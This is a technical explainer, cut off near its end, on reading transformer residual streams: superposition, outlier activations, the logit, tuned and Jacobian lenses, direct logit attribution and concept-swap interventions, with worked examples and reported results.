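# Reading the Residual Stream of Transformer Language Models and Locating Their Computations

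## What is the residual stream?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The network keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, and every layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. The network computes its prediction from the vector after the last layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state.

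*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the account of the residual stream that researchers still use. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. The stream is the obvious place to start because layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

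### From prompt to prediction

Suppose a model continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into five tokens, and an embedding table supplies a vector for each. At this point the vector at "is" encodes little more than the identity of that word. If the model skipped all its layers and went straight to the output, it could only predict what usually follows "is". Elhage and colleagues analysed such a zero-layer model and found that at best it reproduces the statistics of token pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

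Attention therefore has to move the information that the sentence concerns France from an earlier position to the last one. An attention block consists of many heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at "is" with the keys at all positions up to and including that one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at "is". A head with most of its weight on "France" thus copies part of the France vector to the end of the prompt, but only part, because a head typically works with 64 or 128 numbers and the stream has thousands. In a decoder-only model, the usual kind, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

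The other half of a layer is the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward block"). It processes each position separately, mapping the vector into a wider space, applying a nonlinear function, and mapping the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts, though this division is rough.

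Both blocks work on a normalised copy of the stream. In most current models the normalisation is RMSNorm, which multiplies a vector of d numbers by √d and divides it by its length, so that every block receives input of the same size. The stream itself keeps its original scale. With h(l) for the stream entering layer l, the whole update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

where the MLP block sees the stream after attention has already added to it.

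After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If "Paris" has a logit of 18 and "Lyon" one of 15, the difference of 3 makes "Paris" about twenty times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). For scale, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, layer inputs of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

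### A sum whose terms can cancel

Since each layer only adds, one can unroll the update. In a model with L layers, where a(l) and m(l) are what attention and MLP write at layer l:

h(L) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

The final state is the sum of the embedding and every write. The unembedding is linear, so the logit of "Paris" is also a sum, with one term from the embedding and one from each write, all scaled by a common factor from the last normalisation. Researchers often use this decomposition.

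The decomposition of the residual stream into a sum of writes is exact, but it doesn't show what each write causes. Each write depends on the ones before it, so deleting the output of layer 5 changes the inputs to layers 6 and up, and therefore what they write. Writes can also cancel. If an early block adds 3v to the stream, for some direction v, and a later block adds −3v, the sum still includes both terms, but their net contribution to the unembedding's input is zero.

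Elhage and colleagues expected some components to clear information from the stream, because space in it is scarce. In a 50-layer model, the first half of the layers has about a hundred MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream. They also saw hints of this clearing in the weights, such as neurons whose output points almost opposite to their input. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) followed this up in a four-layer model and found that later components erased directions that earlier ones had set. Judging a component by its direct contribution to the logit is misleading there, because later components may cancel that contribution.

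*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the angle between each layer's write, the vector it adds to the residual stream, and the stream itself. A write at right angles to the stream suggests new content, one that points against it suggests erasure, and one that points along it strengthens what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, after a short early phase, most layers in the first half tended to erase. From around the middle, layers mostly strengthened existing content, with writes that were small relative to the stream. The paper notes that a write that erases one thing and adds another would show up only as erasure, so the measure is coarse.

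Some of the newest models no longer use the plain update. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Motif 3* (2026) keep four parallel streams and mix them at every layer. The mixing matrix has nonnegative entries, and each row and column sums to one, so the total over the four streams still grows by addition, with a scaling factor on each write. However, a layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams rather than their total. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, which go further and give each layer a learned weighting over all earlier outputs. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. How well those methods carry over to these newer designs is still largely untested.

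### Why the vector is hard to read

Nothing in the architecture favours having a single coordinate of the stream stand for a concept, for example by being large when the text concerns France. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, changes every individual number but leaves the model's behaviour the same. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space that stand for one concept or property. The dot product of the hidden state with a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present.

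The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak form of it, that some concepts correspond to directions, but also a fair number of counterexamples to the claim that all do.

There may also be more features than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When many features were active at once, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were sparse (usually zero), the networks represented extra ones by using directions that weren't all perpendicular. This is called superposition.

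Three equally important features in two dimensions end up as an equilateral triangle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−1/2, √3/2)
- C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If only A is active, with strength 1, the state is (1, 0), and its dot products with A, B and C are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the right strengths exactly. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the state is (1/2, √3/2) and the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. That state also equals −C, so no readout can distinguish "A and B" from "C with a minus sign". If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors sum to zero and the information about them is lost. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. By the paper's measure, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension.

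The researchers chose the features in these toy networks, so they know that superposition occurs there, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Another difficulty is that the direction for a concept may differ from layer to layer. Although blocks only add to the stream, they can erase content in one direction and write it back in another. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers, assumes that they all share the final layer's coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the logit lens gives uninterpretable results at early layers. Even the paper's own method, which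 corrects for the change in coordinates, returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

A few coordinates hold very large values. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two dimensions in Qwen3-235B exceed 1,000 at the first token, and that one of them is also unusually large at most other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values that appear at a few tokens through Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks when attention and MLP are counted separately. Block 14 writes these values, addition carries them through the middle of the network, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. These large coordinates qualify the rotation argument, which concerns only what the architecture permits, because training evidently singles out particular coordinates.

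The outliers dominate any crude comparison of hidden states. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models like this one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance at the affected layers. The outliers seem to matter mostly through their effect on normalisation. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and one of them is raised to 1,000, RMSNorm shrinks the others to about a sixteenth of their former size. Qiu and colleagues argue that models use outliers for this rescaling. When they capped the values at 100 in a model with no other means of rescaling, training diverged. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave two small models a separate channel for their answers, but the outliers reappeared inside that channel.

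### Three claims about "Paris"

Suppose a researcher examines the hidden state at "is", about two thirds of the way through the network, and reports finding "Paris" there. The researcher could mean one of three things.

"Paris" is decodable from a state if some procedure can recover it from that state. The evidence is a decoder that works on prompts not used to build it, outputs "Rome" when the prompt mentions Italy, and outperforms a control decoder that has no real information to find. Even a decoder that passes these tests may be contributing part of the result. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page of course notes on interpretability, discusses a well-known case in which the logit lens shows English words in the middle of a French-to-Chinese translation. The model may be translating by way of English, or an unembedding trained mostly on English text may map almost any vector to English tokens.

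This state affects the answer, but showing that requires changing the state and measuring the output. Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over many prompts. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction. Activation patching copies in a state from another run, such as one with "Italy" in the prompt. The researcher then measures, for example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and checks that a random change of the same size has a smaller effect. The choice of replacement matters because zeroing a state also removes its outliers, and some of the resulting damage may be unrelated to Paris.

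Decoding can't replace this test. Peng and colleagues trained a model with four parallel streams, zeroed two at a time, then restored one of the two. Streams 1 and 3 held quite similar representations, but restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67 per cent.

An effect can also be real but uninformative. The last hidden state at "is" must affect the answer, since it is the unembedding's only input. The embedding of "France" must also affect it, since the rest of the prompt doesn't name the country.

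**These steps compute the answer.** At least two mechanisms could produce "Paris". In one, MLP blocks at the "France" position write the name of the capital into the stream, and an attention head carries it to "is". In the other, the head carries only the country to "is", and MLP blocks there look up the capital. In both cases, "Paris" is decodable at "is" late in the network and changing the state there changes the answer, so evidence for the first two claims at that position and depth can't show which mechanism the model uses.

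Intervening on an intermediate step can distinguish the two mechanisms. If we replace the representation of the capital at "France" without changing the representation of the country, the answer should change under the first mechanism and remain "Paris" under the second. A claim about the steps a model uses requires such tests for each component and connection in the proposed circuit, and the results must hold for other countries too. It also requires an estimate of how much of the behaviour the circuit leaves unexplained because, as Barez and colleagues warn, an analysis can find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same answer.

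## Can the output readout be used on earlier layers?

A model turns its final hidden state into words by applying a normalisation and then the unembedding. Researchers can apply the same two steps to hidden states from earlier layers. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. *interpreting GPT*, the post describing the work, named the method the logit lens.

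To read the state at "is" after layer 20, treat it as if it were the last state. With U for the unembedding, the scores are

LogitLens(h(l)) = U · Norm(h(l))

Applying softmax to the scores at every layer gives a sequence of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and the last one is the model's real prediction.

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its earliest layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right type. By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer was often among the top few candidates, and the later layers mostly reordered them. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" at some layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The text actually continues with "billion".

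Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens's output only in the last few layers. The model had the information much earlier, since the lens still ranked "plasma" high at the word's first occurrence. So when a token is missing from the lens's output at one position, the model may still hold it elsewhere, or in a form that the unembedding doesn't reveal.

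### What the logit lens leaves out

The final state is h(l) plus everything that the later layers write, so the model's real logits are

logits = U · Norm(h(l) + later writes)

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream, which never happens in training. Nostalgebraist argued that it works because a layer that only adds can easily leave the state as it is, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both would tend to keep the coordinates stable from layer to layer, but neither guarantees it.

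Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method often fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even when they kept the model's last layer in the readout. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, so the method applied at "is" would return "is".

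The lens is also biased toward certain tokens regardless of the prompt. If the later layers always add much the same vector, for instance one that lowers the scores of rare words, leaving it out distorts every reading in the same way. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over a large body of text and compared it with the average of the model's final distribution. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits. Reading the lens's outputs as a belief that changes as evidence comes in is therefore risky, because part of the change from layer to layer would happen on any prompt.

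The logit lens can also miss information in an earlier layer if that layer stores it in different coordinates from those the unembedding uses. Consider a stream with two dimensions, in which the unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Lyon" is (0, 1). Suppose the middle layers store "Paris" along the second coordinate, so the state is (0, 2), and a later layer adds (2, −2) to give (2, 0). Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives "Lyon" a score of 2 and "Paris" a score of 0 in the middle of the network, and the final readout gives the reverse.

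In real models, this basis drift is gradual. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B. These matrices describe the directions in which the states vary. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariance matrices were, even when Belrose and colleagues excluded the two outlier dimensions that otherwise dominated the comparison.

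*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that using the wrong coordinates can badly mislead an analysis. In a 12-layer model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, Oskin tested whether the tokens that one component writes match the tokens that a later component responds to. Oskin found essentially no correlation (−0.02) when describing the write through the unembedding and the response in the later layer's own coordinates. Using the later layer's coordinates for both raised the correlation to +0.28 across the same connections. Oskin computed these coordinates without training, by substituting each token into many contexts and averaging the resulting states at that layer.

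### A learned translation for each layer

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which translates each state before reading it:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the square matrix A(l) changes the coordinates. In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would fix the reading. Each layer gets its own A and b, and the model itself stays frozen. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution P and the lens's distribution Q, averaged over ordinary text:

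KL = sum over all tokens v of P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

This is zero only if the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. No one has to label anything, because the model supplies the targets.

Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased toward particular tokens. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, though its predictions got worse as the layers' covariances diverged. This is consistent with gradual drift. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

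Belrose and colleagues argued that training on the model's own output, instead of on true answers, doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. This is true of the model as a whole, but not of a single layer. Suppose the state at "is" after layer 15 encodes only that the prompt asks for the capital of France, and that an MLP block in layer 22 looks up "Paris". The loss at layer 15 is lowest if the lens outputs "Paris". A linear map can do this. If "capital of France" and "capital of Italy" have different directions, A can send the first to a direction that raises "Paris" and the second to one that raises "Rome". The lens then shows the answer seven layers before the model computes it.

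The output readout can work surprisingly well on earlier layers if much of what the later layers do is linear. In Oskin's model, a fixed linear function of the incoming state accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds. When only that linear part was kept at a position, the model still produced the same token as the full model on about a quarter of the predictions.

Belrose and colleagues tested the lens causally by finding the directions that most affected its output and removing them from the model's hidden states. This had disproportionately large effects on the model's output, but it doesn't show whether the answer is already present. Removing "capital of France" at layer 15 would spoil both the lens's answer and the model's, whichever layer does the lookup. Gurnee and colleagues observed that tuned lenses skip past intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues note that tuned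 lenses do this more than the logit lens. The tuned lens is better for predicting the model's output from the state at some layer, but a closer match to the final output isn't evidence that it describes that layer better. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed, averages a state's local effects on the output instead of fitting a map to the output.

### Splitting the score into contributions

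Researchers call the decomposition of a logit into one term per write direct logit attribution. Basis drift is no obstacle here, because the unembedding's coordinates are the right ones for the final sum. For the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", with u for a row of the unembedding and the final normalisation's scale held at its value in that run:

contribution of a block = (u(Paris) − u(Rome)) · (the block's write × final scale)

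Suppose a small model has one attention block followed by two MLP blocks, with these contributions:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 |
| Attention block | 1.5 |
| First MLP block | 2.3 |
| Second MLP block | −0.6 |

The logit difference is 0.2 + 1.5 + 2.3 − 0.6 = 3.4, which makes "Paris" about thirty times as probable as "Rome". Removing the first MLP block's write takes away its 2.3 and leaves 1.1. If this also shortens the state by a fifth, the final normalisation scales the 1.1 up to 1.1/0.8 ≈ 1.4, so the logit difference falls by 2.0 instead of 2.3.

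Removing a block may also change what the other blocks write. If the second MLP block wrote its −0.6 only to cancel part of what the first had written, it would write nothing once the first was removed, and the difference would be 1.7 (ignoring normalisation). The attention block may matter far more than its direct contribution of 1.5 suggests, because the first MLP block reads what attention has brought in. If removing the attention block reduced the first MLP block's contribution from 2.3 to 0.3, the total would be 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1, and "Rome" would have the higher logit. A component's direct effect is how much its own output changes the logits when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes the resulting changes in what other blocks write.

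*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the error from normalisation alone. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, it compared the attributed contribution with the true direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. The two differed by about 49 per cent of the true effect on average, but matched exactly in a version of the model trained to work without normalisation. The error mattered less in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 completes a span of years, where correcting for normalisation changed only the size of the contributions. Attributions may therefore be safer for comparing components than for estimating how much each one matters.

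Indirect effects can distort the comparison too. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) measured the direct and total effects of 45 components of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. The two were only loosely related. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head in layer 24 had a very large total effect that came mainly through later heads.

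Contributions also cancel on a large scale. Across the 18 models that Oskin studied, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The number of components behind a prediction therefore depends heavily on how one counts them. Oskin's 12-layer model has 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each channel of every attention head. The top 53 account for 90 per cent of the net contribution, but it takes 23,971 to account for 90 per cent of the sum of absolute contributions.

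Oskin prefers the net count, and the ablations partly support it. Removing the 13 largest contributors typically changed the prediction, while removing random components rarely did. However, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the amount the attributions implied, because the remaining components made up for part of the loss.

Oskin then searched for small sets of components that could produce the token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The typical set had eight components. Eight components chosen at random never produced the token in 115 attempts, but the eight largest direct contributors did so only 7 per cent of the time, so ranking components by direct contribution is a poor way to find a set that suffices. More than one set can suffice, since searches from different starting points found sets that overlapped only partly, and a fifth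 of the pairs had no component in common.

Direct attribution is still useful for finding groups of components in current models. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*) looked for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text without copying it literally. They split each head's contribution by the position it reads from, and scored heads by how much more came from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads changed little.

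Removing any heads that write toward the answer might hurt performance, so Gema and colleagues also ablated heads whose contributions were as large but came mostly from outside the passage. Performance stayed near its normal level. Their ranking of individual heads is less reliable. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the top ten by activation patching.

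### Lenses throughout a 70B model

Tuned lenses require a lot of computing resources in large models. LLaMA-3.3-70B has states of 8,192 numbers, so each full matrix A has 67 million entries. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) built OmniLens, a system that needs fewer resources, and trained 482 lenses on this model. Six lenses in each of the 80 layers cover the residual stream and the attention and MLP blocks, and two more read the embedding and the output of the final normalisation.

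OmniLens restricts each matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction:

A = I + (α/r) · B · C

Here C compresses the state to r numbers, B expands them back to full width, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, a lens has about 1.06 million parameters, 98.4 per cent fewer than a full one. All 482 lenses together have 509 million parameters, compared with 5.4 billion for a standard set with one full map per layer.

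The loss also takes a lot of compute, since it compares two distributions over 128,256 tokens for every lens and position. OmniLens computes the terms exactly for the model's 512 most probable tokens and samples another 1,024 from the rest. It weights the sampled terms so that the estimate is correct on average.

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared low-rank and full lenses on GPT-2 Small. Restricting the lenses to low rank raised their average divergence from the model's output only from 0.54 to 0.60. The two agreed on the top token 88.8 per cent of the time in the last layer, but only 56.7 per cent in the first. Even the full lenses matched the model's output worst in the earliest layers, so readings there are the least reliable.

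The low-rank maps differ from compressed copies of the full ones. Cutting a trained full map down to rank 64 raised the last layer's divergence by 54 per cent, while training at rank 64 from the start came within 7 per cent of the full lens. Quite different maps can decode a state almost equally well, so a trained map shouldn't be mistaken for the change of coordinates that the model itself makes.

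In one test, the lenses showed fairly well where to intervene. When a question needs two facts in a row, adding the missing intermediate fact to the stream can correct the answer, and the test used the lenses to choose the layer for adding it. In the 70B model, the chosen layer achieved 82 per cent of the best possible gain, against 66 per cent for the last layer. In an 8B model, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent.

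Toxic language gave a different result. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked the six types of lens location in the 8B model by how much toxic vocabulary the lenses showed, and again by how much subtracting a toxicity direction there reduced toxicity. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. Outputs of MLP blocks showed the least toxic vocabulary but gave the largest reduction. Inputs to MLP blocks showed a lot of it, and subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic. With only six types, the correlation is weak evidence that locations showing more toxic vocabulary are generally worse places to intervene. But the MLP results show that the place where a behaviour is most visible need not be the best place to change it.

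### How much survives the readout?

A lens turns a hidden state into scores for tokens, and a researcher usually looks at only a few of them. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much information this discards. They showed three vision-language models an image and asked them to say in one word whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained small classifiers called probes to recover facts about the image from the hidden states, from tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the highest-scoring tokens in the final output.

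This table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The first three numeric columns show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects, where lower is better.

| Source of information | Object's colour | Object's size | Object's position | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
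| Tuned lens, two tokens at all layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.13 |
| Final logits, two tokens | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| Final logits, as many numbers as the lens row | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.27 |

The final logits for "yes" and "no" carried little information beyond the answer. The logits for the same two tokens across all layers carried much of the information about the object's colour and size, and some about objects not mentioned in the question. A curve of "yes" against "no" across layers therefore reflects information about the objects as well as the model's progress toward an answer. It still omits a good deal of what the full hidden state contains, especially about the background.

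Fedzechkina and colleagues found that probes did about as well on final logits as on lens curves when both inputs had the same number of values. For colour, probes on the final logits matched those on the best hidden state. Many companies let users see the 20 highest logits, so the researchers also tested probes on only those 20. Accuracy dropped, but the probes still recovered many facts that the question hadn't asked about. On the two tasks where the researchers varied the amount of training data, as few as 100 queries were enough for the probes to beat chance.

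## Can unspoken intermediate concepts be read?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens that showed "spider" partway through the network would reveal a step that doesn't appear in the output. The logit lens's output is often illegible at the depths where such steps occur, and the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

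### The average effect of a small change

Suppose we change the hidden state at one position slightly and watch how the states after the last layer move. For a small enough change the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry is the amount by which one coordinate of a final state moves per unit of change in one coordinate of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many prompts, over every position t in a prompt, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

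J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The lens replaces all the layers after l with this one matrix and then applies the usual readout:

JacobianLens(h(l)) = softmax(U · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

This method becomes the logit lens if J is replaced with the identity matrix. It needs no training because backpropagation computes the derivatives. The standard version for Sonnet 4.5 averages over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

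This example is the earlier one of basis drift, with "Rome" in place of "Lyon". The unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (0, 1). The state in a middle layer is (0, 2). The later layers swap the two coordinates, so the final state is (2, 0) and the model outputs "Paris". At the middle layer, the logit lens again gives the wrong city, "Rome". The Jacobian of a swap is the swap itself, so J · (0, 2) = (2, 0). Leaving normalisation aside, the Jacobian lens therefore gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "Rome" a score of 0.

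One can also leave the state alone and carry each token's row back to the middle layer. With u for a token's unembedding row, its lens vector is

v(token) = Jᵀ · u(token)

In the example, the lens vector for "Paris" is (0, 1), the direction in which the middle layer stores it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the final normalisation divides every token's score by the same number, so the dot products between the state and the lens vectors determine how the tokens rank. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, because averaging is linear, a small step along v(token) raises the token's average score faster than a step in any other direction. The same vector can therefore be used both to read a concept and to write it in.

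The average includes later positions because models often look up facts before using them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Models retrieve "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where the next word is "plays", and use it several tokens later. Derivatives taken only at the same position would mostly miss it. Nanda notes that a lens restricted this way was only slightly better than the logit lens in the original paper's comparisons.

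Averaging over contexts keeps the effects that occur in most of them and dilutes the rest. In the earlier example, a later MLP block looks up "Paris" when the state contains "capital of France". Suppose the strength of that feature, x, is 1 in one context out of a hundred and 0 in the others, and the block writes max(0, 2x − 1) along the direction for "Paris". The block then writes 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A line fitted to these points has a slope of 1, which is why a tuned lens can show "Paris" before the lookup. The derivative is 2 when the feature is present and 0 when it's absent, which averages to 0.02, so the Jacobian lens shows almost nothing.

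If "Paris" is already in the residual stream, addition carries it to the final state in every context. The derivative of this addition is about 1 everywhere, so averaging over contexts preserves it. But a step that the model performs in most contexts also survives the averaging, so the lens can still show the result of that step before the model has performed it.

The example also depends on the feature usually being absent. If hidden states were Gaussian, the averaged derivative would equal the slope of the best linear fit, by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to relate the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, then shows how nonlinearity and non-Gaussian states make the two differ.

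Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and larger for rhymes, typing errors and questions in other languages. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in later layers, and the tuned lens showed "red" almost throughout. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

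### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors at a layer can usually be combined to produce any state. Describing a state as a combination of lens vectors is therefore informative only if the combination is limited. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding at most k lens vectors with nonnegative weights. They usually set k to no more than 25.

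This set isn't a linear subspace, which would contain the sum of any two of its points and every negative multiple of each. In the two-dimensional example with k = 1, the J-space consists of two half-lines, one through (0, 1) for "Paris" and one through (1, 0) for "Rome". It contains neither the sum of those two points, (1, 1), nor the negative of the first, (0, −1). For larger k, each choice of k lens vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

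Any state then splits into its nearest point in the J-space, called the J-space component, and a remainder. Finding the exact nearest point would mean trying every set of k vectors, so the researchers use an approximate search that adds vectors step by step. At layers where the lens is legible, about 25 lens vectors typically improve the reconstruction more than random directions do. Together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in hidden states beyond what random directions explain.

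Active lens vectors don't necessarily represent separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, the lens's top 25 tokens at any comma included only about six of the words read so far. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't yet read. The lens vectors seem to represent the category jointly.

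The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a concept from a theory of conscious access in humans. Researchers still debate what the comparison implies about consciousness in language models.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

A lens that shows "spider" hasn't established that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the running model. For two concepts s and t, put their lens vectors side by side in a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the pair of weights c with which the two vectors best reproduce the state. The intervention exchanges the two weights and leaves everything outside the plane of the two vectors as it was:

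c = V⁺ · h

new h = h + V · (swapped c − c)

In the toy example, the state (0, 2) has a weight of 2 on "Paris" and 0 on "Rome". Swapping the weights gives (2, 0), which the later layers turn into (0, 2), and the model answers "Rome". The pseudoinverse matters in real models because lens vectors overlap, so a plain dot product with one would also pick up part of the other.

For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A trial succeeded only if the model's top answer became the one that fitted the replacement. The success rate was 54 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, each figure has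 a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, so it is uncertain whether the swap works better on the larger models.

Such a swap could also succeed because the lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", in which case exchanging the animals would also exchange the answers directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. On Sonnet 4.5, intermediate swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier (the median over successful trials). If they had worked by exchanging the answers directly, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

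The same replacement also has to work for more than one question. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across 16 question types, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved a concept whose lens vector was only weakly active. The swap worked most often for countries and least often for number words, so the 70 per cent figure shouldn't be read as a general success rate for editing concepts.

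### What the rest of the state does

A concept's lens vector might be only one of many directions that would change the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens, split each into its J-space component and a remainder, and swapped along each part separately.

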